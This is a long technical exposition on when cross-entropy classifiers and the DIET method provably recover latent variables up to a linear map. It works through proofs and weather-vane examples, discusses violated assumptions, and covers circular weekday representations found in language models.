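Engineers often add a few extra layers during InfoNCE training and discard them afterwards. The guarantee holds for the output of those layers, not for the features people later use. Reizinger and colleagues also point out that real data probably form clusters instead of spreading evenly. They therefore turned to a simpler method that uses an ordinary linear head.

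### Giving every image its own class

*Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (Balestriero, 2023) introduced a method that labels each training image with its own index in the dataset, so each class contains one image. DIET stands for "Datum IndEx as Target". The network learns to predict the index from randomly altered versions of the image. Its classification head has one weight vector per training image and no biases, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy.

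This task produces useful features, even though it looks pointless as classification. A linear classifier fitted to the features reached 71.4% accuracy on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, although the network was never given the real class labels during training. The main drawback is memory use, since the head grows with the dataset.

Reizinger and colleagues analyse a later version of the method, which Ibrahim, Klindt and Balestriero published in 2024. In their model, each image i belongs to a hidden class C(i), and each class has a cluster vector v on the unit sphere. The latent vector of an image, or of an altered version of it, follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution around its class's cluster vector, with the same κ for all classes. The cluster vectors must meet the diversity condition in the d-dimensional latent space.

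If all image numbers are equally frequent, the true log-odds of image i against image k are the logarithm of the ratio of their two densities. An optimal classifier therefore satisfies

β(w_i − w_k)·h(z) = κ(v_C(i) − v_C(k))·z

for every z on the sphere, where β is a learned factor that multiplies all the logits. The right-hand side is linear in z itself, so the sufficient statistic here is z and not something like z². Choosing d pairs of images with linearly independent differences on the right gives a system of equations that can be solved for h(z), as in the earlier proofs. The solution is a linear function of z. For two images of the same class the right-hand side is always zero, which forces their weight vectors to be equal. In this way the optimal head reveals which images belong together, although no one supplied the classes.

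Which linear map remains depends on whether the training fixes the length of the features or of the weight vectors.

| Length of features | Length of weight vectors | Features as a function of z | Weight vectors as a function of cluster vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1 | Rotation or reflection | The same map, and β = κ |
| Fixed at 1 | Free | Rotation or reflection | The same map times κ/β, plus a constant vector |
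| Free | Fixed at 1 | Rotation or reflection, times κ/β | The same rotation or reflection, without the factor |
| Free | Free | Some invertible linear map | Some affine map |

When the features have length 1, the linear map sends the unit sphere to itself, so it can only rotate or reflect. Fixing only the weight vectors to length 1 constrains the map less directly. The cluster vectors and weight vectors then both lie on a unit sphere, but a map that stretches space can still keep a few points on the sphere. The theorem therefore needs a stronger diversity condition, which almost every choice of at least 2d cluster vectors meets. (The main text has the factor κ/β upside down for this case, but the proof has it right.) When both lengths are free, as in the original method, the head can undo any stretching of the features.

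The theorem covers only plain cross-entropy, but Balestriero trained with strong label smoothing, which takes 80% of the target probability from the correct image number and spreads it evenly over all image numbers. The optimal classifier then mixes the true probabilities with a constant, so its log-odds are no longer linear in z.

The other assumption is about the altered images. If a hidden class contains many images, the model implies that an altered version of one photograph resembles the original no more than it resembles any other photograph in that class. Reizinger and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. Their theorem also allows each image to form its own class, where the cluster vector represents the original and the distribution around it represents the altered versions. But then the alterations must scatter the latent vector equally in all directions around the original,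 and cropping a picture changes an object's position and size but not its shape.

The proof doesn't depend on the labels being image numbers. If each image is labeled with its class number instead, the equation for the log-odds has the same form, and DIET becomes ordinary supervised classification.

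## When does ordinary supervised classification recover the true latent variables?

When class labels replace image numbers, the theorem covers the most common way of training an image classifier. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the process generating each picture draws a class c at random, then draws a latent vector z, usually close to a class-specific vector v_c. The generator then turns z into the picture x. The vector v_c is an unobserved part of the true process, while w_c is the weight vector that the network learns for the same class.

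The theorem has six assumptions:

- The vectors v_c have length 1, and their differences span the d-dimensional latent space. This is the diversity condition applied to the true process, and it takes at least d + 1 classes.
- All classes are equally likely.
- Within class c, z follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution on the unit sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The concentration κ is the same for all classes.
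- The generator is continuous and injective.
- The encoder is continuous and has d features, as many as the latent space has dimensions.
- The encoder and the linear head together form a global minimiser of the cross-entropy.

Under these assumptions, h(z) = Az for every z on the unit sphere, where A is an invertible matrix. The features and weight vectors can have any length here, and fixing their lengths restricts A as it does for DIET.

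### The proof

1. The expected cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. One is the average entropy of the true class probabilities, which the network cannot change. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. A global minimiser therefore outputs the true class probabilities for almost every picture. Since the generator and the encoder are continuous, it does so for every picture that the generator can produce.

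2. The generator is injective, so the picture determines z, and the true probability of a class given x is its probability given z. By Bayes' rule this is p(z | c)·p(c)/p(z). In the ratio between classes a and b, p(z) cancels. The class frequencies cancel because they are equal, and the normalising constants of the two densities cancel because they depend only on κ and d. The true log-odds are therefore κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

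3. The network's log-odds are (w_a − w_b)·h(z). By step 1 they equal the true ones:

(w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

4. Keep one class b fixed as a reference and write down this equation for each of the other K − 1 classes. Let D_w be the matrix with rows w_a − w_b, and D_v the matrix with rows κ(v_a − v_b). Then D_w h(z) = D_v z for every z on the sphere.

5. D_v has rank d because the differences between the true class vectors span the latent space. As z moves over the sphere, the vectors D_v z therefore span d dimensions. They equal D_w h(z), so D_w must have rank d as well.

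6. D_w has d columns, so it has a left inverse, (D_wᵀD_w)⁻¹D_wᵀ. Multiplying both sides of the equation in step 4 by it gives h(z) = Az, with A = (D_wᵀD_w)⁻¹D_wᵀD_v. A is invertible, because D_w A = D_v and D_v has rank d.

Step 1 assumes that some continuous encoder can bring the divergence to zero. If none could, the global minimiser would only be the best available approximation, and its probabilities could differ from the true ones. Reizinger and colleagues address this in their proof for DIET, and the same argument applies here. The sphere is closed and bounded, so a continuous injective generator has a continuous inverse on the set of pictures it produces. Tietze's extension theorem extends this inverse to all other arrays of pixels. The resulting continuous encoder outputs z itself, and with the weight vectors κv_c it predicts the true probabilities. In practice, the network must be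 flexible enough to invert the generator.

Reizinger and colleagues use a longer argument to get from step 4 to the conclusion. They first show that h is injective, because two latent vectors with the same features would have the same log-odds and would therefore be equal. They then apply the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which says that any continuous map from the unit sphere in d dimensions to a space of d − 1 dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. An injective h cannot do this, so its values cannot all lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions. Their argument is correct, but counting ranks gives the same conclusion without topology and also works when the latent vectors don't lie on a sphere.

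### Forecasting from a weather vane

Suppose a camera photographs a weather vane once a day, and the label is that day's weather: dry, snow or rain. The photographs differ only in which way the vane points. If θ is the angle from east, measured anticlockwise, the latent vector is z = (cos θ, sin θ), a point on the unit circle. On dry days the directions cluster around east, v = (1, 0). On snowy days they cluster around 120°, a little west of north, and on rainy days around 240°, a little west of south. The three labels are equally common, and κ = 2.

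When the vane points due north, z = (0, 1). The inner products κ v_c·z are 0 for dry, 1.732 for snow and −1.732 for rain. Their exponentials are 1, 5.652 and 0.177, which add up to 6.829. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.146 for dry, 0.828 for snow and 0.026 for rain.

The simplest optimal classifier has the features z and the weight vectors 2v_c. Another has these features:

h(z) = (z₁ + z₂, 2z₂)

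This encoder turns the circle into a tilted ellipse. The logits stay the same if the head uses the weight vectors (2, −1) for dry, (−1, 1.366) for snow and (−1, −0.366) for rain. When the vane points north, the features are (1, 2) and the logits are 2 − 2 = 0, −1 + 2.732 = 1.732 and −1 − 0.732 = −1.732, as before. The logits are also unchanged in every other direction, because each new weight vector is 2v_c multiplied by the inverse transpose of the matrix that the encoder applies to z.

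One can also derive the encoder from the head. With these weight vectors, the model's log-odds of snow against rain are 1.732·h₂, and the true log-odds are 3.464·z₂, so h₂ must equal 2z₂. The model's log-odds of dry against rain are 3h₁ − 0.634h₂, and the true ones are 3z₁ + 1.732z₂. Substituting 2z₂ for h₂ gives h₁ = z₁ + z₂. Any other encoder with this head would get some of the probabilities wrong.

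Another encoder keeps the features on the circle but moves each direction θ to the angle θ + 15°·sin(3θ). This function is continuous and injective, so the features still determine the direction exactly. With the weight vectors 2v_c, this encoder gives the following probabilities.

| Direction of the vane | True probabilities (dry, snow, rain) | Bent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (east) | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | The same |
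| 30° | 0.828, 0.146, 0.026 | 0.693, 0.283, 0.024 |
| 60° | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 | The same |
| 90° (north) | 0.146, 0.828, 0.026 | 0.283, 0.693, 0.024 |

No choice of head can make this encoder's outputs match the true log-odds everywhere. The network's log-odds of snow against rain are a·cos θ′ + b·sin θ′, where θ′ is the angle of the features and a and b depend on the head. The true log-odds are 3.464·sin θ. The encoder leaves 0° and 60° unchanged, so matching the true log-odds at 0° requires a = 0, and matching them at 60° then requires b = 3.464. But the encoder maps 30° to 45°, so the network's log-odds there are 2.449, while the true ones are 1.732.

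The bent encoder nevertheless has the same accuracy as the optimal one. The most likely label changes only at 60°, 180° and 300°, and the bending leaves these three directions in place, so the classifier picks the same label for every photograph. Only its confidence is wrong, which at 30° raises the expected loss from about 0.53 to 0.58. Therefore h must be linear if the classifier gets the probabilities exactly right, but it need not be if the classifier only picks the most likely class every time.

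### The assumption that carries the result

The von Mises-Fisher distributions, their shared concentration and the equal class frequencies are used only in step 2 of the proof. All they contribute is that the true log-odds are linear in z. One could therefore drop all three and assume directly that

p(c | z) = exp(w*_c·z) / Σ_j exp(w*_j·z)

for some fixed vectors w*_c whose differences span the latent space. This is the log-linear posterior. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, take this route (Klindt is also one of the authors of the 2024 theorem). If there are as many features as latent variables, their theorem again concludes that h(z) = Az, by essentially the rank argument above. (They also treat other numbers of features.)

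The sphere is no longer needed, and this matters because few real quantities lie on one. If the latent variables of the drawing program were position p and size s, the sphere would require p² + s² = 1, so the position of an object would determine its size up to sign. With the log-linear posterior, z can have almost any distribution. Its components may be correlated, which ICA does not allow. Its possible values only have to span the latent space, as otherwise the vectors D_v z in step 5 could span fewer than d dimensions. (On an unbounded latent space, a continuous injective generator can have a discontinuous inverse, in which case a continuous encoder may not reach the minimum. Zhou and Klindt call their generator continuous and invertible, but the proof also needs the inverse to be continuous.)

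Quite different processes lead to a log-linear posterior, and Zhou and Klindt distinguish them by causal direction. In the first kind, the label comes before the latent variables, as when a person thinks of a digit and then writes it down. The weather vane is an example, as are classes that form Gaussian clouds with different means μ_c and the same covariance matrix Σ. The log-odds of two such classes are (μ_a − μ_b)ᵀΣ⁻¹z plus a constant. If the head has biases, they can absorb the constant, and h is then affine.

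Zhou and Klindt's own example of this kind uses non-negative latent variables that are independent within each class and follow exponential distributions. For two latent variables, the density in class c is

p(z | c) = λ₁λ₂·exp(−λ₁z₁ − λ₂z₂)

where the rates λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the class. Suppose the rates are 1 and 4 in class A, 2 and 2 in class B, and 4 and 1 in class C. The product λ₁λ₂ is 4 in all three classes, so it cancels in the log-odds. The log-odds are z₁ − 2z₂ for A against B and 2z₁ − z₂ for B against C. These are linear and independent of each other, so an optimal classifier with two features recovers both latent variables up to a linear map, although neither the latent variables nor the class distributions resemble anything on a sphere. Zhou and Klindt require equal products in general, and describe this as equal entropy across classes. For linear recovery the requirement is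 a convenience, since unequal products would only add constants that biases could absorb.

In the second kind of process, the latent variables come first and the label depends on them. For example, an annotator looks at a photograph of a scene and hesitates between several labels. The log-linear posterior is then an assumption about annotators: the log-odds of their answers change linearly with the latent variables. How often each scene occurs doesn't matter. The proof applies to both kinds of process because it uses only the probability of a label given z, not the order in which the label and z arose.

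### The truth as a second model

Put this way, the theorem is the agreement theorem of Roeder and colleagues, where one of the two models is the true process, with features z and class vectors w*_c.

The diversity condition is an assumption only about the true process, and step 5 derives it for the network. This is useful because we can inspect a trained head but not the true class vectors. If the weight vectors of an optimal classifier with d features fail the condition, then either the true class vectors fail it too or some other assumption is false. But satisfying the condition does not show that the assumptions hold, because a head can satisfy it even if the true log-odds are not linear in the latent variables. With the cubic log-odds from the first section, for example, the two weight vectors of an optimal classifier must differ, which is all the condition requires for a single feature.

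The two theorems therefore use the same algebra but different assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues add a description of how pictures and labels could arise so that the true process belongs to the model family, and a proof that a continuous encoder can then reach the minimum.

### Is cross-entropy all you need?

The title of the 2024 paper is stronger than its theorem. Reizinger and colleagues restrict the claim in the abstract to "a certain DGP" (data generating process). The choice of loss is one of the least important ingredients. The proof uses cross-entropy only in step 1, to make the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and other losses do this too. One example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others. Its expected value is also lowest when the predicted probabilities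 are the true ones. A classifier trained with the Brier score would therefore recover the latent variables under the same assumptions, provided it kept the softmax and the linear head.

The softmax and linear head make the network's log-odds linear in its features, and the assumption about the data makes the true log-odds linear in z. Together, these imply that the features recover z up to a linear transformation. The engineer can choose the softmax and linear head but can't control whether the data satisfy the assumption.

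Describing the weather vane differently shows how much depends on the second. We can treat a new angle, φ = θ + 15°·sin(3θ), as the latent variable instead of θ. A new generator can compute θ from φ and then produce the photograph as before. The photographs and labels are exactly the same, so the optimal classifiers are too. Their features are linear in (cos θ, sin θ), and therefore not in (cos φ, sin φ). The theorem applies with θ as the latent variable, which the network has recovered, but not with φ, which the network has distorted. We can find out which angle is the vane's real direction with a compass, but not from the photographs and labels.

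If there are d + 1 classes and none of their probabilities is ever zero, we can always define the latent variables as the d log-odds against a reference class. The posterior is log-linear in these by definition, and an optimal classifier with d features that span the whole feature space represents them linearly. The theorem is therefore informative only when we have independent reason to think that the log-odds are linear in quantities of interest, such as position and size.

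Some consequences of the assumption can be tested without knowing z. With more than d + 1 classes, the true log-odds against a reference class must all lie in a d-dimensional subspace. If the latent vectors lie on a sphere, the log-odds must also lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, which for the weather vane is an ellipse. Confirming both predictions would not show which coordinates on that surface are the true ones, because the log-odds are the same whether the vane is described by θ or by φ. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their analysis is whether a true process of their sparse kind exists, which is "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

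Reizinger and colleagues also claim that an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is enough to recover the latent variables. This holds only for tasks with a log-linear posterior, which many ordinary tasks don't have. But they are right that the labels need not name any latent variable, which is rather surprising. The classifier was never given the vane's direction, and any other kinds of weather would have worked as well if the differences between their true class vectors had spanned the plane.

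Suppose that each kind of weather comes with two opposite wind directions. Dry days cluster around 0° and 180°, snowy days around 120° and 300°, and rainy days around 60° and 240°, with all six clusters equally common and κ = 2 for each. The generator has not changed, and three labels are still enough for two features. But each label is now as likely at z as at −z. The log-odds at z and −z are therefore equal, and an optimal classifier with two features must give opposite directions identical features. Since opposite directions are also equally common, a linear probe for the direction would have an R² of 0.

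This example breaks only the assumption that each class forms a single cluster. If an annotator split every kind of weather by wind direction, the assumption would hold again, and training on the six finer labels would recover the direction. DIET would also recover the direction under its own assumptions, because its theorem concerns the clusters, whatever labels people give them. In this case, the network learns more about the vane by predicting each photograph's serial number, as it does in DIET, than by predicting the weather.

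## What happens when the assumptions about the data fail?

When each kind of weather had two opposite wind directions, only one assumption failed, yet the classifier lost the direction entirely. Other violations do much less damage. We can see how much by working out how each violation changes the true log-odds, which the central equation of the proof sets equal to the network's log-odds.

### Unequal class frequencies

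Let π_c be the frequency of class c. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds then contain an extra constant:

(w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z + ln(π_a/π_b)

Reizinger and colleagues assume that all classes are equally frequent, which makes the constant vanish, but they concede that many real datasets are unbalanced. If the head has biases, these absorb the constants and h is affine, as in the last section.

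Without biases, the outcome depends on the number of classes. Suppose that half of all days are dry, a quarter have snow and a quarter have rain. The log-odds of dry against rain rise by ln 2 = 0.693. With the weight vectors 2v_c, the optimal features are (z₁ + 0.231, z₂), so the whole circle moves slightly east. This works because three classes give two equations for two features, which can be solved whatever the constants are. In general, d + 1 classes and d features give an affine h.

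Suppose we now add a fourth class, fog, which clusters around due west and is half as common as each of the other three. The class vectors satisfy 2v_snow + 2v_rain − 3v_fog − v_dry = 0. If we combine the logarithms of the four true probabilities with the same coefficients, the terms in z cancel and leave 3 ln 2 for every photograph. For a network without biases, the same combination is e·h(z), where e = 2w_snow + 2w_rain − 3w_fog − w_dry. With two features, this can equal 3 ln 2 everywhere only if all the feature vectors lie on a line. But features on a line cannot reproduce log-odds that vary in two independent directions, so no network with two features and no biases gets all the probabilities right. Even the global minimiser gets some of them wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

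One repair is a third feature that has the same value for every picture and serves as a bias. Another is to divide each example's loss by the frequency of its class, which makes the network learn the probabilities that would hold if all classes were equally common.

Zhou and Klindt claim that their results "extend verbatim" to unequal class frequencies once the average over classes is subtracted from the logits. Unequal frequencies add a constant to each class's logit, and the paper gives this constant the wrong sign (it is +ln π_c, where π_c is the frequency of class c). Subtracting the average doesn't remove these constants, because they differ between classes. The classifier head has no biases, so the claim holds only if a spare feature can supply the constants or if they happen to fit without one.

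The paper's simulations show that the classifier's bias terms matter, though not enormously. The simulations used five latent variables, 100 classes and exponential distributions. The products of the rates differed between classes, which adds constants to the log-odds just as unequal class frequencies do. These constants had a standard deviation of 2, so a typical one corresponds to a sevenfold difference in frequency. The R² of a linear fit fell from 0.995 to 0.960 for a classifier without bias terms, but only to 0.990 for one with them.

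Biases also allow classes to have different concentrations. If class c has concentration κ_c, the log-odds of class a against class b are (κ_a v_a − κ_b v_b)·z plus a constant, which the biases absorb. The diversity condition then applies to the vectors κ_c v_c. A head with biases therefore doesn't require the shared concentration that Reizinger and colleagues assume.

### Log-odds that are not linear in the latent variables

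Suppose the true log-odds equal (w*_a − w*_b)·q(z), where q(z) is a list of M functions of the latent variables. If the network has M features and the diversity condition holds for q, the proof gives h(z) = A q(z), much as it did for time-contrastive learning. A linear probe can therefore exactly recover a latent variable if that variable is a weighted sum of these functions plus a constant.

Gaussian classes that differ in both mean and variance are a mild case. As with the time segments, their log-odds contain both p and p², where p is the position. With two features, biases and three sufficiently different classes, the optimal features are affine functions of p and p². They trace a parabola, so h is not linear, but a linear probe still recovers the position exactly. However, the classifier needs extra features to represent the quadratic terms. With ten latent variables, it needs up to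 65 features, for 10 linear terms and 55 quadratic ones.

When the list q contains only p³, or only a square as in time-contrastive learning, a linear probe cannot recover the position exactly. The log-odds can also flatten out. For example, if the position has a Laplace distribution in each of two equally common classes, with log-densities −|p − 1| and −|p + 1| up to constants, the log-odds rise from −2 to 2 between the two centres and are constant beyond them. An optimal classifier with one feature therefore gives objects at positions 2 and 5 the same feature value.

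Zhou and Klindt also replaced the exponential distributions in their simulations with three others and scored the networks by the mean correlation coefficient. If the classes differ only in scale, we can work out for each distribution which function of z the log-odds are linear in.

| Distribution of a latent variable within a class | Log-odds are linear in | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
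| Exponential | z | 0.994 |
| Gamma | z | 0.990 |
| Weibull with shape k | zᵏ | 0.984 |
| Log-normal | ln z | 0.668 |

The order is the one the theory predicts. The Weibull result also shows that a high correlation proves little, because an optimal classifier would have learned a power of z, which can correlate closely with z itself. The score for the log-normal distribution may also be low because these networks had non-negative outputs, while ln z has no lower bound.

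### The choice of coordinates

In the last section, we could describe the weather vane by its compass angle or by a distorted angle without changing any photograph or label. Similarly, for any latent variables z and any continuous map T with a continuous inverse, we can replace z with z′ = T(z) and the generator g(z) with g(T⁻¹(z′)). The optimal features Az then equal A T⁻¹(z′), which is linear in z′ only if T is linear.

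So the log-odds can be linear in at most one description, apart from linear changes of variables. The theorem guarantees that an optimal classifier recovers this description if it exists, but the proof gives no reason to call its variables the true ones.

The difference matters even for something as simple as size. If the log-odds are linear in an object's width, a linear probe can recover the width exactly but not the area. An experimenter could easily miss this, because for squares whose widths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for area would still have an R² of 0.94. If the log-odds were linear in area instead, a linear probe could recover the area exactly but not the width.

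Some coordinates are arguably natural because of how things move. Pushing an object one centimetre to the right adds the same amount to p wherever the object starts. Suppose another continuous coordinate T(p) also has this property, so that T(p + a) − T(p) depends only on a. Then the graph of T must be a straight line. The pushes therefore determine the coordinate up to its unit and origin, which is about as much freedom as the theorem leaves. This argument works well for position because it doesn't depend on the classifier or the labels.

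Choosing a coordinate by finding a natural action that changes it by a fixed amount works less well for other variables. Adding a centimetre to an object's width changes the width by a fixed amount, whereas enlarging the object by a tenth changes the logarithm of the width by a fixed amount. Both actions are natural, but they single out different coordinates. For the roundness of an outline, it's hard to think of any such action.

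A more serious objection is that the labels need not be log-linear in the natural coordinate, even if everyone agrees on what that coordinate is. How objects move doesn't determine how an annotator's hesitation between "disc" and "rounded square" changes with position or width. Whether the classifier recovers the natural coordinate is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires measuring the natural coordinate separately.

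Training on several unrelated sets of labels for the same pictures would give some evidence of whether the network has recovered the true latent variables. If the features learned from each set were linear functions of one another, the recovered coordinates would not be specific to one task. But they could still share a distortion, for instance if all the annotators perceived size in the same nonlinear way.

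### Pictures that do not determine the latent variables

If one object blocks another from view, or if the camera's resolution is too low, two different latent vectors can produce the same picture, so the generator is not injective. An encoder must give identical pictures identical features, so h cannot be an invertible linear map. The classifier is also not guaranteed to represent the visible variables linearly and lose only the hidden ones.

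Suppose the camera stands south of the weather vane and photographs only its silhouette. A vane pointing north-east looks the same as one pointing south-east, so the photograph shows z₁ but not the sign of z₂. The true class probabilities given the photograph are averages over the two possible directions. With the three equally common kinds of weather and κ = 2, snow and rain become equally probable in every photograph. The log-odds of dry against snow are

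3z₁ − ln cosh(1.732·z₂)

where z₂² = 1 − z₁². They are −3 when the vane points west, −1.07 when it points north or south, and 3 when it points east. The horizontal component z₁ increases by 1 in each half of this range, but the log-odds rise by 1.93 in the first half and by 4.07 in the second. An optimal classifier's feature bends accordingly, although z₁ is visible in every photograph. The bend arises because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

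Hidden variables are harmless if the labels don't depend on them. If all latent vectors that produce the same picture have the same log-odds, averaging over them leaves the log-odds unchanged, and the classifier recovers the part of z on which the labels depend. The theorem therefore requires only that the picture determine this part of z.

Noise can also leave the recovery linear, though it limits accuracy. Suppose the position p has a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every class, and camera shake moves the picture sideways by a Gaussian amount ε. The picture then shows p + ε, which is still Gaussian with equal variance in every class. The log-odds are therefore linear in p + ε, and an optimal classifier with one feature recovers p + ε up to an affine map. If the variance of the shake is a quarter of the overall variance of p, a linear probe for p has an R² of 0.8. Noise added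 separately to each pixel has no such simple formula, but the errors largely average out when many pixels carry information about the position.

### Angles and rotations

The weather vane's direction is a periodic variable. The classifier recovers the point (cos θ, sin θ), not the angle θ, which jumps from 360° back to 0° as the vane passes east. No weighted sum of continuous features can make that jump. If all directions were equally common, a linear probe for the angle would reach an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61, even with perfect features. A linear probe for the sine and cosine would reach an R² of 1.

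Symmetric objects need different coordinates for orientation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a picture of it determines its angle θ only up to multiples of 90°. The generator is therefore not injective in θ, but it can be injective in (cos 4θ, sin 4θ), and a classifier might recover those coordinates. Someone who probed for cos θ would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the network does not encode orientation.

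Rotations in three dimensions are harder. Reizinger and colleagues name an object's pose as a limitation of their theorem, because the set of all rotations is not a sphere. They also excluded periodic variables such as orientation from their image benchmark tests. Three numbers can describe any small change of pose, but no continuous encoder with three or even four features can give every rotation its own feature vector.

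The log-linear version of the theorem can avoid this problem. We can write each rotation as a 3 × 3 matrix and use its nine entries as the latent vector. The rotation matrices form a curved three-dimensional surface that spans the nine-dimensional space, and the proof requires nothing more of them. If the log-odds are linear in the nine entries and there are at least ten classes, an optimal classifier with nine features recovers the entries up to a linear map. The difficulty for linear recovery is the assumption about the log-odds rather than the curvature, though Zhou and Klindt leave latent variables on curved surfaces to future work.

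In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations in language models, which learn to predict the next word or part of a word. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions, reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time, and looked for structures that do not split into simpler parts.

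Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle with evenly spread points is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (cos²θ + sin²θ = 1) however the circle is rotated. The researchers intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as adding a number of days to a weekday, and concluded that the models use the circles in the calculation.

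These results contradict the idea that every feature is a single direction, but not the idea of linear recovery. Engels and colleagues themselves call the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. An encoder can be linear in (cos θ, sin θ) without having any single direction that measures θ. (The circles come from hidden layers, whereas the theorem concerns the last layer before the logits.)

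It is less clear whether the weekday circle represents a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues reported that early times of day shift a weekday's representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven weekdays. They found the same shifts, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Descriptions unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the average representations of different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

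Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation along the circle while the model was predicting an hour, for example after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the representation the same distance outside the circle, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When they moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

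Seven points on a circle are weak evidence for a continuous latent variable, since many different curves pass through them. Linear recovery is also trivial if we represent each weekday by a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 in the other six. Every function of the weekday is linear in these vectors, because the columns of A can be the features of the seven days. The claim that the seven days lie in order around a circle in a plane is more informative, and we can test it without assuming anything about the space between them.

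### Correlated variables and shifted inputs

The theorem allows correlated latent variables as long as the log-odds are linear, unless the correlation is perfect. If an object's size in the training pictures is always twice its position, the latent vectors lie on a line and don't span the plane. The classifier never receives pictures in which size is not twice position, and the theorem doesn't constrain its features for such pictures.

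Strong correlation between latent variables mostly makes it harder for the experimenter to tell which ones the network has recovered. Suppose the labels depend only on size, and the network's one feature is the size. If position and size have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe for position has an R² of 0.81, even though the feature contains no information about position beyond what can be inferred from size. The experimenter can detect this by testing the probe on pictures in which position and size vary independently.

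Zhou and Klindt simulated correlation within classes by linking exponentially distributed latent variables through a Gaussian copula, which makes variables dependent without changing their individual distributions. With a copula correlation of 0.5, the R² of a linear fit fell from 0.995 to 0.971. Dependence alone may not explain the drop, since variables within Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix can be strongly correlated and the log-odds still linear. But here the copula adds a class-dependent term to the log-density. This term doesn't cancel in the log-odds, so they are no longer exactly linear.

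The inputs may also change after training. If only the class frequencies change, the encoder remains optimal. Adding ln(π_new/π_old) to the bias of each class corrects the probabilities, and the old probes still work.

Features may not be linear in the latent variables at values the training pictures didn't cover. For example, a classifier trained only on northerly winds can have features that are exactly linear on the northern half of the circle and arbitrary on the southern half. Within the range of the training pictures, an exact linear relation holds everywhere, so a probe fitted to one part of the range also works in another. Testing the probe on a different part of that range is therefore stricter than computing a single R². Suppose a classifier trained on positions between −2 and 2 has the feature p³. A probe fitted only to pictures with positions spread evenly between −1 and 1 has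 a fairly high R² of 0.84, as in the first section. But its prediction is 1.4p³, so it predicts 11.2 for an object at position 2.

A change in the generator is the hardest case. If a new camera turns the same latent vectors into different pictures, the composed map changes from f(g(z)) to f(g′(z)), and training did not constrain f on pictures that only g′ produces. The features may remain linear in z if the new pictures are similar enough to the old ones, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

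## How many classes and feature dimensions does recovery need?

The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues assumes that the network has as many features as the data has latent variables, and that the class vectors span the latent space. Few real networks meet these conditions. Some networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have 768 features and others have 2,048, and nobody knows how many latent variables the photographs have. Zhou and Klindt work out what an optimal classifier learns when the number of features differs from the number of latent variables.

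### Counting the directions that matter

The posterior is assumed to be log-linear, so each class has a true class vector w*_c, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix W*. Subtracting the average row from every row leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The effective dimension n' is the rank of this centred matrix, which is the number of independent directions in latent space along which the class probabilities change.

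Suppose the drawing program's true class vectors, with entries for position, size and roundness (p, s, r), are (0, 3, 0) for squares, (1, 3, 0) for discs and (0, 3, 1) for rounded squares. The matrix of these vectors has rank 3, but size adds 3s to every logit, so it doesn't affect the labels. Centring sets the middle column to zero, which leaves n' = 2. The labels can also depend on a combination of variables. If there are two labels with log-odds p + s, only the sum of position and size affects the labels, so n' = 1.

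With K classes, the centred rows add up to zero, so n' is at most K − 1. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives a local version of this limit that doesn't need the log-linear assumption. Because the class probabilities always add up to one, their gradients add up to zero and span at most K − 1 directions at any point. Without log-linearity, these directions can change from point to point. For example, if the odds of two labels depend only on an object's distance from the centre of the picture, only one direction matters at each point, but both of the object's coordinates matter overall.

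### More features than necessary

Let m be the number of features. Theorem 4.1 states that if m is at least n', every global minimiser satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A has rank n' and ν(z) lies in directions that the head ignores. The part Az is linear, while ν can be any continuous function of z.

1. W* (centred) has rank n', so it is the product of a matrix with n' columns and a matrix with n' rows. An encoder can output the second matrix times z, with zeros for any spare features, and the head can use the first. This classifier predicts the true probabilities, so every global minimiser must do so too.
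2. As in the earlier proof, this gives D h(z) = D* z, where the rows of D are the differences between the network's class vectors and the rows of D* are those between the true ones.
3. Split h(z) into a part in the span of the rows of D and a part ν(z) perpendicular to all of them. D sends ν(z) to zero, so the first part alone must satisfy the equation. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse D⁺ gives this part as D⁺D* z, so A = D⁺D*.
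4. The latent vectors span the latent space, so the equation in step 2 puts every column of D* in the span of the columns of D. It follows that DA = D*, and A has the same rank as D*, which is n'.

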